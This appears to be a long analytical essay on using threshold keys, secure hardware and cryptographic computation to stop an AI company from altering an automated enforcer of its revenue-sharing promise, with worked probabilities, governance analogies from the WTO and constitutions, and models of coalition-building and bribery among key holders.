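The quorum controls whether the enforcer can start and which version runs. In a system like EigenAI's, servers make these checks automatically, so the list of authorised versions matters more than the number of shares. If the AI company maintains the list, it can add a version that pays less, and all nine servers will send their shares to it. Changes to the list should therefore also need six signatures.

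The holders have less control over an enforcer that is already running, because they cannot take back a key they have released. To stop it, they would need a separate off-switch. *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023), a joint project of the Future of Life Institute and the company Mithril Security, describes a proof of concept for one. It let the owner of a model lease it to an untrusted borrower, who could neither read the weights nor remove the off-switch. However, a single owner controlled the switch, and the system ran on ordinary Intel processors and was not ready for real use.

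Restarts are also a weakness. After a power cut, which the company can cause if it runs the building, the enforcer needs six shares again. Four holders can then keep it switched off by refusing to provide theirs.

The protection itself need not slow AI models much. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran models on the same machine with the protection on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3 percent of their speed. A model with 229 billion weights, running on four of Nvidia's B200 chips, lost about 1.5 percent. Badly configured systems lost 30–40 percent, and training lost 10–13 percent. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks that put the overhead below 7 percent. Asad and Grunseid did not test whether the protection works.

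Its main weakness, like that of Shamir's cheque-signing device, is that the whole key exists inside one machine, if only briefly. *The Native-Signature Boundary in Post-Quantum Distributed Authorization* (2026) makes the same point about secure devices that hold a complete signing key, since anyone who breaks into one can bypass the quorum. The manufacturer is another point of failure because attestations depend on keys it controls. A dishonest manufacturer, or a thief with those keys, could vouch for a fake environment, and six honest holders would then send their shares to an attacker.

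In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers defeated widely used trusted execution environments from Intel and AMD. Both companies replied that they had not designed the products to withstand such physical attacks. That reply may satisfy a customer who trusts the cloud provider's physical security, but it is much less reassuring when the promisor owns the data centre, because the hardware is then supposed to constrain the party that has physical access.

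### Running the model without decrypting it

Two branches of cryptography avoid putting a whole key in one machine. *Secure multi-party computation* spreads a calculation over several servers, each holding only shares of the numbers. *Homomorphic encryption* lets one computer add and multiply encrypted numbers to produce an encrypted answer that only someone with the decryption key can read.

The first method's arithmetic resembles secret sharing. Suppose one of the enforcer's weights is 5, and two servers hold the shares 9 and 13, which add up to 22, or 5 modulo 17. To multiply the weight by a public input of 3, each server multiplies its share by 3. The results, 10 and 5 modulo 17, add up to 15, which is 5·3, and neither server has learned the weight.

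If the input x is secret as well as the weight w, the servers cannot simply multiply their shares. One standard solution is for a dealer to choose two random numbers, a and b, in advance and give the servers shares of a, b and ab. The servers then reveal x − a and w − b to each other. These differences look random, so they give nothing away, and the servers can use them to compute shares of the product:

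w·x = ab + (x − a)·b + (w − b)·a + (x − a)·(w − b)

With x = 3, w = 5, a = 7 and b = 12, the four terms are 16, 3, 2 and 11 modulo 17. They add up to 32, which is again 15 modulo 17. The servers need new random numbers for each such multiplication. Comparisons and the other non-linear steps in a language model take even more work and account for much of the total.

This arrangement would give holders closer control than an attested machine does, because the servers must cooperate in every calculation. If each holder ran a server, they could stop the enforcer at any moment by disconnecting their servers. But researchers have mostly tested language models this way with two or three servers. With two, either can stop the enforcer alone and both together can rebuild its weights, which is far from a six-out-of-nine threshold. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026), one of the newest two-server systems,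 assumes that the servers do not collude and that even a corrupt server follows the protocol.

Das, Azad and Saxena (2026), in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*, reviewed 62 systems that run language models and similar networks in these ways. One of them is PUMA, a three-server system from 2023. Two newer systems use homomorphic encryption: Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, published theirs in September, and You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, followed in November. Their timings give an idea of the cost, where a token is a word or part of a word:

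| System | Method | Model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Two servers | GPT-Neo | 5.1 seconds to process 128 tokens, plus 4.4 seconds to prepare keys |
| PUMA | Three servers | LLaMA-7B | 164 seconds for each further token |
| Fan and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption, one Nvidia H100 chip | Llama-3-8B | 366.4 seconds to process 128 tokens |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption, one Nvidia H100 chip | Llama-3-8B | 94.5 seconds to process 128 tokens |
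| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption, eight Nvidia H100 chips | Llama-3-8B | 25.3 seconds to process 128 tokens |

These are small models by current standards. Das and colleagues found that the largest model run with full cryptographic protection had stayed at 13 billion weights since 2024, while ordinary models had passed a trillion. They project that a model with 70 billion weights would take between about two minutes and several hours per token, 1,000 to 100,000 times slower than normal. *From Models to Services* (2026) likewise finds that most evaluations stop at much smaller models.

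An enforcer that pays once a quarter can work slowly, but these systems may be too slow even for that. At the 27 minutes per token projected for a three-server system like PUMA, a 1,000-token decision would take about 19 days. At 2.3 hours per token, the figure for one of the two-server systems, it would take 96 days, which is longer than the quarter. Neither estimate includes the time to read the company's accounts.

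The homomorphic systems in the table are also unsuitable because they hide a user's question from the company that runs the model but leave the weights unencrypted on the server. Custody of an enforcer requires encrypted weights. Cheng describes a version in which the owner encrypts every weight and must decrypt every answer, and estimates that it would run about 1,000 times slower than normal. Nine holders could share the decryption key, and six of them would then have to approve every payment order. Even so, encryption does not force a server to run the right program. Fan and colleagues assume that the server will, but a company trying to escape a promise might run a different one.

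Protecting only the final arithmetic might be more practical. Once somebody has settled the revenue figure, calculating the payment takes one multiplication, which several servers can do jointly and instantly. The AI's judgement about what counts as revenue would then need some other protection.

### Dividing the weights among the holders

A much faster option is to split the model among the holders. Each holder keeps some of the layers, runs them on incoming data and passes the result to the next. Martic, Leike and colleagues proposed this in *Scaling Shared Model Governance via Model Splitting* (2018) because encrypted computation was far too slow for training large networks.

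Five-ninths of a model may be a good start on rebuilding the rest, however, whereas five shares of a 6-of-9 key reveal nothing about the key. Martic and colleagues measured how much training it takes to restore a model's original performance when someone has some of its weights and all of its training data, or a simulator of the environment it learned in. They tested models that recognize images and models that play video games. The game-playing models were harder to restore because the attacker lacked records of how the trained model had played. The difficulty depended more on the type and position of the missing weights than on their number. They concluded that splitting a model might work where training is very expensive.

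Splitting the enforcer into nine equal parts would not give nine holders equal power, because some parts are easier to replace than others. An AI company that trained the enforcer is particularly well placed to replace missing parts, since it already has the training data and the computers. If each part exists only once, any holder can also stop the enforcer by withholding or losing their part.

Later work has not removed the difficulty. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) still lists shared governance of models as an open problem. Cheng proposes publishing most of a model and withholding a small critical part, perhaps small enough to run under multi-party computation, but notes that anyone who can make unlimited authorised queries to such a model can eventually reconstruct what it does. An enforcer that makes a few decisions a year would reveal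 less, provided that the company cannot query it in between. Das and colleagues mention attacks in 2026 that recovered weights that had been shuffled to protect them, and users' inputs from models split between parties.

### What the keys do not reach

All of these designs protect a particular set of weights or group of machines, and the company may be able to break its commitments without touching either.

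The company may have kept an unencrypted copy of the enforcer from before the holders received their keys. Unless the model was trained inside protected hardware, its weights were readable during training, and nobody can prove that every copy is gone. A copy cannot by itself redirect the payments, but the company could retrain it to pay less and try to install it in place of the original. The company could also present the same accounts to the copy in many ways to find out which produces the smallest bill. Training the enforcer inside attested hardware from the start would help, with the 10–13 percent overhead that Asad and Grunseid measured.

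The company may not even need a copy, because it can train a new model to do the same job. Reading accounts and calculating a percentage probably doesn't require the most advanced AI, so a replacement may be cheap. To prevent this, the holders need the bank's cooperation. The bank could, for example, accept only payment orders signed with a key that the original enforcer holds. The company would then have to persuade the bank, or a court, to change the arrangement, which is a real obstacle but one created by the bank's contract and the law.

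The keys also do not control the company's revenue. An attestation proves which program ran, but not that the accounts the program read were true. If the company moves its sales to a subsidiary, or sells its AI services cheaply to a partner and takes its profit there, an enforcer that nobody has tampered with will calculate the share correctly, but from too little revenue. Customers could pay into an account that the enforcer controls, but the company would still have to direct them to it. The chips could provide a cross-check. Petrie and Aarne describe how guarantee processors could count the operations that a group of chips performs. If a company's chips performed twice as many operations as last year but its reported revenue had halved, the beneficiaries would have good reason to ask for an audit.

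Finally, the company has physical possession of the machines. It can unplug them, cut their network connection or destroy them, and no signature can prevent this. A tamper-proof enclosure can even make it easier to stop the enforcer. If the chip destroys itself when someone drills into it, the company cannot alter the enforcer but can stop it by drilling. The holders could keep encrypted copies of the enforcer in several buildings that the company does not control, or even in different countries. They would also need chips to run the copies and access to the company's accounts, and only the company might be able to provide that access.

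## Choosing the threshold and what happens when holders disagree

The cryptography works equally well for a 2-of-9 rule and a 9-of-9 rule, so whoever sets up the enforcer has to choose the threshold. Raising it makes the enforcer harder to corrupt but also harder to repair.

### Two kinds of cost

The classic account of this choice is Buchanan and Tullock's *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), a chapter of their book *The Calculus of Consent*. They imagine a group member who must pick a voting rule before knowing what the group will vote on. The member expects some losses from decisions that others take against the member's interests, which Buchanan and Tullock call external costs. These are highest if any one person can act for the group, and they fall to zero under unanimity, because each member can block a harmful decision. Decision costs are the time and effort of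 reaching agreement, and they rise with the number of people who must agree. The best rule is the one with the lowest sum of external and decision costs.

Decision costs rise most steeply near unanimity. Under a 6-of-9 rule, five holders who agree on a change can choose their sixth from the remaining four, so a holder who demands too much gets nothing. Under a 9-of-9 rule, every holder's signature is required, so each can demand most of the gain in return for signing. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of the book, describes towns where objections from 20 percent of nearby property owners block an exception to the zoning rules. Getting consent from the other 80 percent is much easier than getting it from everyone. A 6-of-9 key also requires unanimity once three holders have lost their shares, because all six remaining holders must sign.

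Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority. They expect people to want stricter rules for decisions that could take away property, since those losses may be severe. A promised payment is much like property, so cutting it should probably require more signatures than fixing the software that calculates it.

They assume that people choosing a rule don't know which side of later votes they will be on, which gives them a reason to choose a fair one. This assumption fits an AI company's promise badly, because a company that promises a share of its revenue knows it will be the one paying. It therefore has a strong reason to propose a rule that it expects to be able to satisfy later.

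### Six of nine in numbers

Suppose each of the nine holders independently has a 0.2 chance of being corrupt, meaning willing to sign an order that breaks the promise. The chance that exactly six are corrupt is 84 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8³, or 0.28 percent. Adding the chances of seven, eight and nine brings the total to about 0.31 percent.

Now suppose the holders are honest, but each has a 0.2 chance of being absent or refusing when the enforcer needs a repair. Four such holders are enough to block it, which happens about 8.6 percent of the time. Other thresholds give different balances:

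| Signatures needed | Corrupt quorum | Repair blocked | Corrupt quorum, if one event may capture six holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 0.31% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 7 | 0.03% | 26% | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.002% | 56% | 0.5% |
| 9 | 0.00005% | 87% | 0.04% |

The last column adds a 5 percent chance that a single event captures six holders at once, such as a new law or a merger that gives them the same owner. At a threshold of six, this raises the risk from 0.31 percent to about 5.3 percent (5 percent plus 95 percent of 0.31 percent), which is 17 times as high and comes almost entirely from the single event.

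Adding holders helps much less than it seems to, because what they have in common matters more than how many there are. If holders failed independently, a 12-of-18 rule would cut the risk of a corrupt quorum to about 0.002 percent and the risk of a blocked repair to 5.1 percent. But an event that captured two-thirds of the holders would still capture a quorum.

These probabilities are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones for an AI enforcer. They also don't account for how long each failure lasts. A blocked repair can often wait until an absent holder returns, whereas a corrupt quorum needs to form only once. If the 0.31 percent were an independent yearly risk, it would add up to about 9 percent over 30 years. That is a reason to set the threshold somewhat higher than the risk in a single vote would justify.

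### An election lost with one key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the professional body for the cryptographers who design these schemes, could not recover the result of one of its own elections because its threshold was too high. Three trustees each held part of the decryption key, and all three had to take part so that no two could collude to decrypt the result or individual votes. One of them lost their part. The association's statement, which Gutmann (2025) reposted in *When your security is too secure*, called this an "honest but unfortunate human mistake". Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* identifies the trustee as Moti Yung. heise online's *WTF* remarks that the cryptographers had apparently worried much more about collusion than about locking themselves out.

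The journalist Graham Turner reports that for the rerun, the IACR replaced Yung, who had resigned, and adopted a 2-of-3 rule and clearer written procedures for trustees. If each trustee has a 1 percent chance of losing a key, a 3-of-3 rule fails about 3 percent of the time and a 2-of-3 rule about 0.03 percent. But any two trustees can now decrypt the votes without the third.

The IACR could hold its election again, but the enforcer's holders could not start over after losing four keys unless the designers had provided a way to recover them. Someone could also use any such recovery method to take control of the enforcer.

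### Update rules for chips that rival states share

Aarne and Petrie address these problems for AI hardware in an appendix to *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). They imagine rival states using flexHEG chips, the sealed chips that accept only approved rules, to bind one another. In their basic design, a small set of approvers must all sign each update. An update expires after, say, three months, and the chips then lock unless their owners have installed a new one. If the approvers can't agree on the next update, a smaller number of them, such as a majority, can extend the current one.

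Unanimity protects each state from the others, but it also means a new safety rule passes only if the most risk-tolerant approver accepts it. A longer list of approvers will probably include someone even more risk-tolerant. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the approvers to be a few major states or blocs, with the smaller states perhaps acting together as one approver.

The alternative is a k-of-n vote, in which large states could have several votes and even some multinational companies might have one. If a state can't block a change alone, the others could slow down a type of chip that only it uses, or force it to share its technology. To block a change alone, it needs n − k + 1 votes. (Aarne and Petrie write n − k, which is one too few. If a change needs six of nine votes, a state with three can't stop the other six from passing it.) Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto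 to protect themselves, although a state that doesn't know whether it will be the one outvoted might accept majority rule as a check on everyone's power.

Updates expire so that no state can hold on to an old version while its rivals adopt stricter rules, which would leave it the only one able to break those rules. The first updates might last only a month so that engineers could fix bugs quickly, and later ones might last longer.

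But combining expiry with unanimity lets any approver refuse to sign the next update and demand concessions as the deadline approaches. The most dangerous case is a state that has secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, because its refusal would disable everyone else's chips while its own kept running.

Extensions are meant to prevent this. If one approver's signature can extend the current version, nobody can shut the system down alone. But an approver could publicly sign a strict new update, secretly extend the old version, and keep using it in some of its data centres. The chips there could not detect that a newer version existed. Requiring a majority to approve extensions makes this harder, but with only three approvers, two could refuse an extension to put pressure on the third.

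Aarne and Petrie offer two further remedies. Chips could report which version they are running, although a state could claim that some of its chips were lost in transit. Alternatively, the approvers could keep their signing keys in devices that number every signature and refuse to sign two conflicting updates. How to build such a system is still a research question.

Another option is to accept the veto, so that AI development continues only while every major party consents. A party might then use its veto to demand safer systems or a fairer share of the benefits. A veto over research chips would do less damage if the chips used for finished AI systems could keep running without new signatures.

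This would require a *baseline ruleset*, a restrictive set of rules that the chips fall back on when an update expires. It would always allow small computations, so Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. K-of-n voting would be less threatening because outvoted states could operate under the baseline instead of accepting rules they disliked. But Aarne and Petrie doubt that major states would accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely, and they think a baseline would be very hard to build into early versions.

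### What happens if nobody acts

In Aarne and Petrie's design, expiry puts pressure on everyone who wants to use the chips. If an enforcer expires, the pressure falls on the beneficiaries, because the company saves money when the payments stop.

Four refusals protect the payments if the enforcer runs until the holders change it, but end them if it needs regular renewal. The four holders needn't be corrupt, because absence also blocks a renewal. If each holder has the 0.2 chance of absence or refusal used above, each renewal has an 8.6 percent chance of failing. With quarterly renewals, the chance of at least one failure in ten years is about 97 percent. Many of these lapses would be short, but a company that wanted to renege could use one to argue that its obligation had ended.

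An extension rule that lets any four holders extend the current version fixes much of this. The enforcer then stops only if six holders refuse, the same number needed to change it, and the ten-year risk of a lapse falls to about 12 percent. In general, any n − k + 1 holders should be able to extend. If an extension takes more signatures than that, fewer holders are needed to stop the enforcer than to change it.

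The designers could also choose a fallback that the company dislikes. When a version expired, the enforcer could keep paying at the last agreed rate, or the bank could hold back some of the company's revenue until the holders renewed. The drawback is that a faulty enforcer would also keep running.

A renewal requirement can let a single party disable an institution, as the United States did with the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body, which hears appeals against rulings in trade disputes. JURIST's *US blockage of judges disables World Trade Organization appeals court* (2019) explains that the body normally has seven judges on four-year terms and needs three to hear a case. Appointing a judge takes consensus, so any member country present can block it. The United States blocked every appointment and renewal for more than two years, without having to amend a treaty or dismiss a judge.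 According to METI, Japan's trade ministry, terms began to run out in June 2017, one judge was left by December 2019, and a year later there were none.

On 23 June 2026 the United States blocked, for the 98th time, a request from 130 members to fill the vacancies on the WTO's Appellate Body (Kanth 2026, *US again extends Appellate Body paralysis amid DSS reform talks*). Four months earlier it had lost a case over some of its own tax credits and appealed to the same body, which had no members (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

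The WTO's founders had already solved this problem for rulings. Under the earlier system, a ruling became binding only if every country accepted it, including the loser, and from the early 1980s losers increasingly refused. The founders reversed the rule, so a ruling now stands unless all members agree to reject it. But appointments still needed every member's consent, and the United States stopped the appeals by withholding its own. The European Union long ran a similar risk with frozen Russian assets, because one member could end the freeze by refusing to renew it. An enforcer's designers would therefore have to look for every step that needs fresh consent, including replacing retired key holders and renewing the contract with the data centre.

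### Delays before a change takes effect

A timelock is a compulsory delay between when a change is approved and when it takes effect. The enforcer's hardware might accept a signed update today but not run it for twelve months. Greece has a timelock on changes to its electoral law (Tsebelis 2021, *Constitutional Rigidity Matters*). A new electoral law applies at the next election only if two-thirds of parliament supports it. Otherwise it applies from the election after that, when the majority that passed it may no longer be the one that benefits.

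An enforcer could have a similar rule, under which a change with six signatures takes effect after a year and one with eight takes effect at once. But if each holder is absent or unwilling to sign a fifth of the time, eight signatures are unavailable more than half the time, and a fault might keep sending money to the wrong people for a year. Four holders could be allowed to place disputed payments in a separate account in the meantime. They could also use this power to stop the payments, so each hold should expire after a few weeks and the money should go to the beneficiaries unless six holders decide otherwise.

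The delay gives the beneficiaries a warning, which is useful if they can act on it. They might go to court, or persuade one of the six to withdraw a signature, if the hardware allows that. If the company controls all six and the courts won't intervene, the beneficiaries get one more year of payments and then the payments stop.

A second vote after the delay is stronger. Tsebelis notes that an amendment to the Greek constitution has to pass two successive parliaments with an election in between, once by three-fifths and once by a simple majority. If nine new holders, independent of the old ones, took over between the votes, the chance of two corrupt quorums in a row would be 0.31 percent squared, or about one in 100,000. If the same nine people vote twice, the second vote adds little beyond time to reconsider.

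### Consent from separate groups

A compound quorum requires signatures from several groups. Suppose the company appoints three of the nine holders, public bodies appoint three, and the beneficiaries elect three. If a change needs two signatures from each group, six holders can still approve it, but only 27 of the 84 possible combinations of six qualify.

With the same invented probabilities as before, and assuming that the one large event captures the company's group and the public bodies' group whole, the rules compare as follows:

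| Rule | Corrupt quorum, holders independent | Corrupt quorum, with the capture event | Repair blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any 6 of 9 | 0.31% | 5.3% | 8.6% |
| Any 7 of 9 | 0.03% | 2.5% | 26% |
| 2 of 3 in each group | 0.11% | 0.6% | 28% |

If holders are corrupted at random, the compound quorum does worse on both counts than requiring a seventh signature. It does better when the company gains control of whole groups. If the company controls the six holders outside the beneficiaries' group, it needs one of the beneficiaries' three holders under the 7-of-9 rule, but two under the compound rule. Those three also have the most to lose from signing, which the table does not reflect.

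Buchanan and Tullock reach a similar conclusion about two-chamber parliaments in *The Bicameral Legislature*. In their example, nine voters belong to three interest groups called Labor, Property and Trade. Each group elects one member of the first chamber. The second chamber also has three members, but each represents one voter from every group. Labor and Property can always outvote Trade in the first chamber. To control the second, the same alliance must have elected two of its three members. If one of those two depends on a Trade voter instead, nothing that harms Trade can pass both chambers.

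A second legislative chamber elected in the same way as the first would add delay but little protection. Brunell and Feld (2012) summarize the claim that one coalition is less likely to control both chambers the more they differ in whom they represent. Two panels of key holders appointed by the same government would have the same weakness.

Some constitutions give a veto to whoever stands to lose. The law article *The Senate* quotes a clause of the US Constitution under which no state can lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. The enforcer's beneficiaries could have a similar veto over any change that might reduce their payments. The veto should not extend to every repair, because then their representatives could refuse to fix a fault that overpaid them. Somebody would have to decide which changes count as reductions and who speaks for "the public", a much larger and vaguer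 group than a company's shareholders.

### Changing the rules for making changes

Every protection so far is a rule stored in the enforcer's hardware, and a quorum can change such rules. Suppose that cutting the payments takes eight signatures, a year's delay and the consent of the beneficiaries' holders. Replacing a key holder takes only six signatures and no delay, because holders retire and the designers wanted replacement to be easy. Six corrupt holders can then do the following:

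1. They sign an update that replaces the other three holders, including any who represent the beneficiaries, with people they control.
2. All nine sign a second update that removes the delay and the beneficiaries' veto.
3. All nine sign a third update that cuts the payments.

Each step follows the rules in force at the time. The strict protections for the payments were only as strong as the loose rule for replacing holders. Constitutions can have the same problem. Tsebelis mentions that Britain, Turkey and Taiwan all changed their amendment rules during the period he studied. The US clause about the Senate has a similar gap, since it protects each state's vote but not the clause itself. In theory, one amendment could repeal the clause and a second could then change the votes.

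Changing the list of holders, the thresholds or the delays should therefore require at least as much consent as changing the most protected rule. That makes it harder to replace someone who has retired or died, which brings back the danger of deadlock. One solution is to let each group choose its own successors, so that no quorum can fill another group's seats. The company's appointees would choose the company's replacements, and the beneficiaries would elect theirs.

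Someone also has to choose the first list and the first threshold. Buchanan and Tullock recognize that a rule for choosing rules would itself need a rule, and so on endlessly. They stop the regress by assuming that everyone agrees at the first stage. An AI company and the public might reach such an agreement while the company still needs a permit or political support, but it would be much harder afterwards.

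Some rules could restrict what later rules may contain. Aarne and Petrie would like to forbid future rules that single out particular states, but they doubt that anyone can express this precisely enough for a chip to check. A *ratchet*, which lets the rules change in only one direction, is easier. Their example is a ruleset that can only become more permissive. Designers could achieve this by letting chip owners decline any update, though owners could then also decline security patches. Aarne and Petrie think such a ratchet might suit the period after a serious AI accident, when states could first ban all large computations and then permit them type by type.

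For the company's promise, the ratchet would work in the opposite direction, letting the percentage rise but never fall. Hardware can easily compare two percentages, but comparing two definitions of "revenue" is harder. The hardware could apply the old and new definitions to the same past accounts and reject the new one if it led to a smaller payment. That would catch crude attempts to lower the payment, but a definition written to pass the test could still lead to a smaller payment on next year's accounts.

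### Do strict amendment rules prevent change?

National constitutions offer the largest body of evidence on whether a formal threshold makes much difference, and it suggests that thresholds matter less than the arithmetic implies. Ginsburg and Melton, in *Does the Constitutional Amendment Rule Matter at All?* (2015), concluded that a country's amendment rule predicts constitutional change less well than its "amendment culture", which they measured by how often the country had amended its previous constitution. Their data covered 790 constitutions, and the variables describing the formal rules were "never statistically significant". Tarabar and Young (2019), in *What Constitutes a Constitutional Amendment Culture*, similarly note that measures of formal difficulty often don't match how frequently countries amend their constitutions.

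If this carried over to enforcers, the choice between six and seven signatures would matter less than whether the holders thought they could reasonably revise the promise.

Tsebelis disputes the finding. He argues that the amendment rate under an earlier constitution is a poor measure of culture. It is nearly a past value of what Ginsburg and Melton want to explain, and including it makes the other variables look weaker than they are. Their sample also includes dictatorships, which may ignore their constitutions altogether. Tsebelis instead studied 94 democracies and scored each by adding up the majorities an amendment needs in its elected bodies and referendums. On this measure, stricter rules did go with fewer amendments, and the pattern was clearer for important amendments than for trivial ones.

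The effect is moderate, however. The standardized coefficient is −0.335, which in a regression with one explanatory variable means that strictness accounts for about 11 percent of the differences between countries. Tsebelis argues that strict rules make amendments rare, but countries with loose rules may or may not have a reason to amend. This explanation seems more plausible than the claim that rules don't matter, at least in countries that follow them. It also fits the enforcer, since a low threshold does no harm until somebody wants to renege.

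An enforcer's threshold might be stricter in practice than a constitution's, because the hardware rejects an update with only five of the six required signatures, however willing people are to make the change. But people who can't amend a constitution sometimes replace it, and a company can likewise replace an enforcer. Earlier work by Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, which Tsebelis discusses, found that constitutions are generally less likely to be replaced if they are easier to amend. Tsebelis doubts the result, partly because they inferred ease of amendment from how often countries actually amended. Yet among the democratic constitutions that have lasted more than a century, he counts three with strict amendment rules (those of the United States, Canada and Austria) and six with loose ones, including Norway's and the Netherlands'. Nine constitutions are too few to prove the point, but they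 give some reason to doubt that the highest threshold makes a commitment last longest. If an enforcer has a fault and nobody can get six signatures to fix it, the company can more easily justify building another.

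## How a coalition reaches the quorum, and what it costs

A company that wants to escape a 6-of-9 rule needs six signatures, and it may have decades to collect them. Any group of holders large enough to authorise a change is a *winning coalition*. It is *minimal* if losing any one member would leave it short. Under this rule, the minimal winning coalitions are the 84 possible groups of six. Four holders who agree to refuse form a *blocking coalition*.

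### What six holders could gain

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1962 that people form coalitions just large enough to win, because surplus members take a share of the winnings and add nothing. The argument, as quoted in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, applies when one side's gain is the other's loss, members can pay each other, and everyone is rational and perfectly informed.

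Suppose the company owes the public $90 million this year. Six holders could sign an order that instead pays each of them $15 million. A seventh member would cut each share to less than $13 million, so the six have no reason to add one. In practice the company would probably organise the coalition and keep most of the money, but it too would want to pay as few people as possible.

Holders who are beneficiaries have less to gain from joining the coalition. If each of the nine represents a ninth of the beneficiaries and values that group's money as their own, joining raises what each receives from $10 million to $15 million, a gain of $5 million. Suppose exposure would cost a holder $40 million in fines and lost income. A holder with no stake in the promise gains on average by joining if the chance of exposure is below 37.5 percent (15 ÷ 40), while a holder with a stake gains only if it is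 below 12.5 percent (5 ÷ 40).

These holders also have to think about the next coalition. The three losers could offer three of the winners $20 million each and still have $10 million each for themselves. The new alliance would be no safer, because however the nine divide the money, the six with the smallest shares can vote to take the other three's shares. If a random group of six won each year, each holder would be in it two-thirds of the time and receive an average of $10 million a year, which the promise already pays them without the risk.

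The six therefore gain only if their coalition lasts. They could try to make it permanent by replacing the other three holders. But if the company chooses the replacements, it controls three keys. It then needs only three of the original six to reach the quorum next time, so it can stop paying the rest.

Riker's condition of perfect information is also unrealistic, since people who agree to sign may back out. If each recruit has an independent 90 percent chance of signing, six recruits will produce six signatures only 53 percent of the time. The chance of getting at least six signatures rises to 85 percent with seven recruits and 96 percent with eight. A cautious organiser would therefore recruit more than six, although each extra recruit is another person who might go to the police.

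### Adding up the holders' prices

The simplest estimate of a quorum's cost is the sum of the six lowest prices. Suppose eight holders would break the promise for 1, 2, 2, 4, 6, 10, 25 and 60 million dollars, and the ninth would not do it for any amount. The six cheapest cost $25 million in total, much less than the $90 million the company would save in a year, and the integrity of the other three makes no difference. If the enforcer needs renewal, the company can pay the four cheapest $9 million in total to refuse.

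Replacing the two cheapest holders with people nobody can bribe would raise the price of a quorum from $25 million to $107 million. One more such person would bring the number of incorruptible holders to four, and the company could not buy a quorum at any price. Replacing only the $60 million holder would leave the price at $25 million. Designers should therefore worry most about the holders who are cheapest to bribe.

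Part of a holder's price is compensation for the risk of punishment. *TEE-BFT* (2025), which analyses collusion among data-centre providers, models this using the prize and each member's penalty and chance of detection. It treats detection as independent, so if each member has a 20 percent chance of being caught, all six escape only 26 percent of the time. It also assumes that colluders collect the prize over time. Those who could read secret stock-market orders, for example, would need access for a long time to extract much of the market's value, and other traders might notice and leave. Similarly, if a court could restore the public's payments after six months, the company would save $45 million in total instead of $90 million a year indefinitely.

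*When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026) applies similar reasoning to keys that hide blockchain transactions until it is too late to exploit them. If a committee uses a new key in each period, a leaked key exposes only one period, so the penalty only has to exceed the profit from that period. If the key stays in use, one leak exposes every later period too. Changing the committee's members doesn't help unless the key also changes.

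Another disadvantage of a single threshold key for the enforcer is that six holders can rebuild it and keep using it. They could redirect $90 million a year for 20 years, or $1.8 billion in total, so the penalties would need to be about 20 times as large as for a single year.

### Bribes that the briber never pays

The sum of the six lowest prices can greatly overestimate the cost of reaching the quorum. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2007) describes how an outsider can get a committee to approve something that every member opposes, at almost no cost, by offering to pay extra for decisive votes.

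Suppose again that each holder loses $10 million if the promise is broken. The company privately offers each of them $11 million for signing if their signature turns out to be decisive, and $1,000 if it doesn't. A signature is decisive if exactly five others sign. Each holder then faces these outcomes:

| Other holders who sign | Result of refusing | Result of signing |
|---|---|---|
| Four or fewer | No loss | Gain $1,000 |
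| Exactly five | No loss | Lose $10 million, receive $11 million |
| Six or more | Lose $10 million | Lose $10 million, receive $1,000 |

Signing is better in every row, so all nine holders sign. No single signature is then decisive, and the company pays $9,000 in total, while the holders lose $90 million between them.

The company doesn't need to make this offer to all nine holders. If it makes the offer to seven, all seven sign, no signature is decisive, and it pays $7,000. If it makes the offer to only six, every signature is decisive and it pays $66 million, so Riker's minimal coalition is by far the most expensive. Raising the threshold doesn't protect against this offer unless it requires unanimity. The company still pays only $9,000 under an 8-of-9 rule, but it pays $99 million under a 9-of-9 rule.

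Dal Bó notes that talking doesn't help the voters unless they can make a binding agreement. All nine may promise each other to refuse, but each still does better by signing, whatever the others do.

Dal Bó suggests that the model may help explain why political favours seem so cheap, and cites American data in which interest groups received benefits worth around 10,000 times what they spent. These data are weak evidence for decisive-vote bribes in particular, because interest groups can get favours cheaply in many other ways.

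### What defeats the offer

The trick depends on several assumptions, including that the holders believe the company would pay $66 million if exactly six of them signed. A company that deals with many committees might have a reputation for paying. Otherwise it could lock up the money in a program that pays automatically, much like the devices described in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*. *Baryonic Keys and the Inheritance of Crypto-Assets* (2026), which concerns digital wills, cites research showing that people can organise and pay for such collusion without trusting each other.

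The company must also be able to see who signed. If it can base payment only on whether the change passes, it has to compensate six holders in full, which costs slightly more than $60 million. The same is true if it pays a flat price per signature, at least when everyone knows what the holders stand to lose.

When holders' losses are private, even flat bribes can cost less in total if the briber pays more people. *Buying voters* (2024) gives an example with three voters, two of whom must agree, where each voter's loss is a random number between 0 and 1. To guarantee a win by bribing only two voters, the briber must pay each of them 1, or 2 in total. If the briber makes offers to all three, each voter is less likely to be decisive, so just under 0.3 each is enough, or about 0.9 in total.

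Holders who mind signing, whatever the result, are harder to buy. They may have a conscience, or expect to lose their position once the public learns how they voted. The company must then pay each of them for that personal cost even if their signature isn't decisive. With a personal cost of $5 million, seven holders cost about $35 million. At $13 million, they cost more than the $90 million that the company would save in a year. (Dal Bó's general formula has the briber pay every member of the committee, but one more than the threshold is enough.)

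A few incorruptible holders raise the price more here than in the simple estimate. If three of the nine always refuse, each of the other six is decisive, and the price rises from $7,000 to $66 million.

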